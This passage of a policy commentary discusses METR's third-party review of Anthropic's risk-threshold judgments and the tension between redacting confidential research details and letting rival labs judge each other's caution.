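Even so, METR's work gives outsiders a second opinion they lacked under the old RSP, when Anthropic's staff judged for themselves whether a model had crossed a threshold. METR, which had inside access, agrees with Anthropic that the risk is low but disagrees about why, and it doubts one of Anthropic's threshold decisions. Outsiders still have to trust METR on much of the reasoning, and Anthropic is not obliged to accept METR's view.

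Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The worry is legitimate, since details of how one lab speeds up its research could help others do the same. But rivals would need some of the same evidence to judge whether Anthropic is being careful, and Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors applies only if it has such evidence about them. If every lab withholds this evidence to protect its lead, each can reasonably say it does not know enough about the others to slow down.
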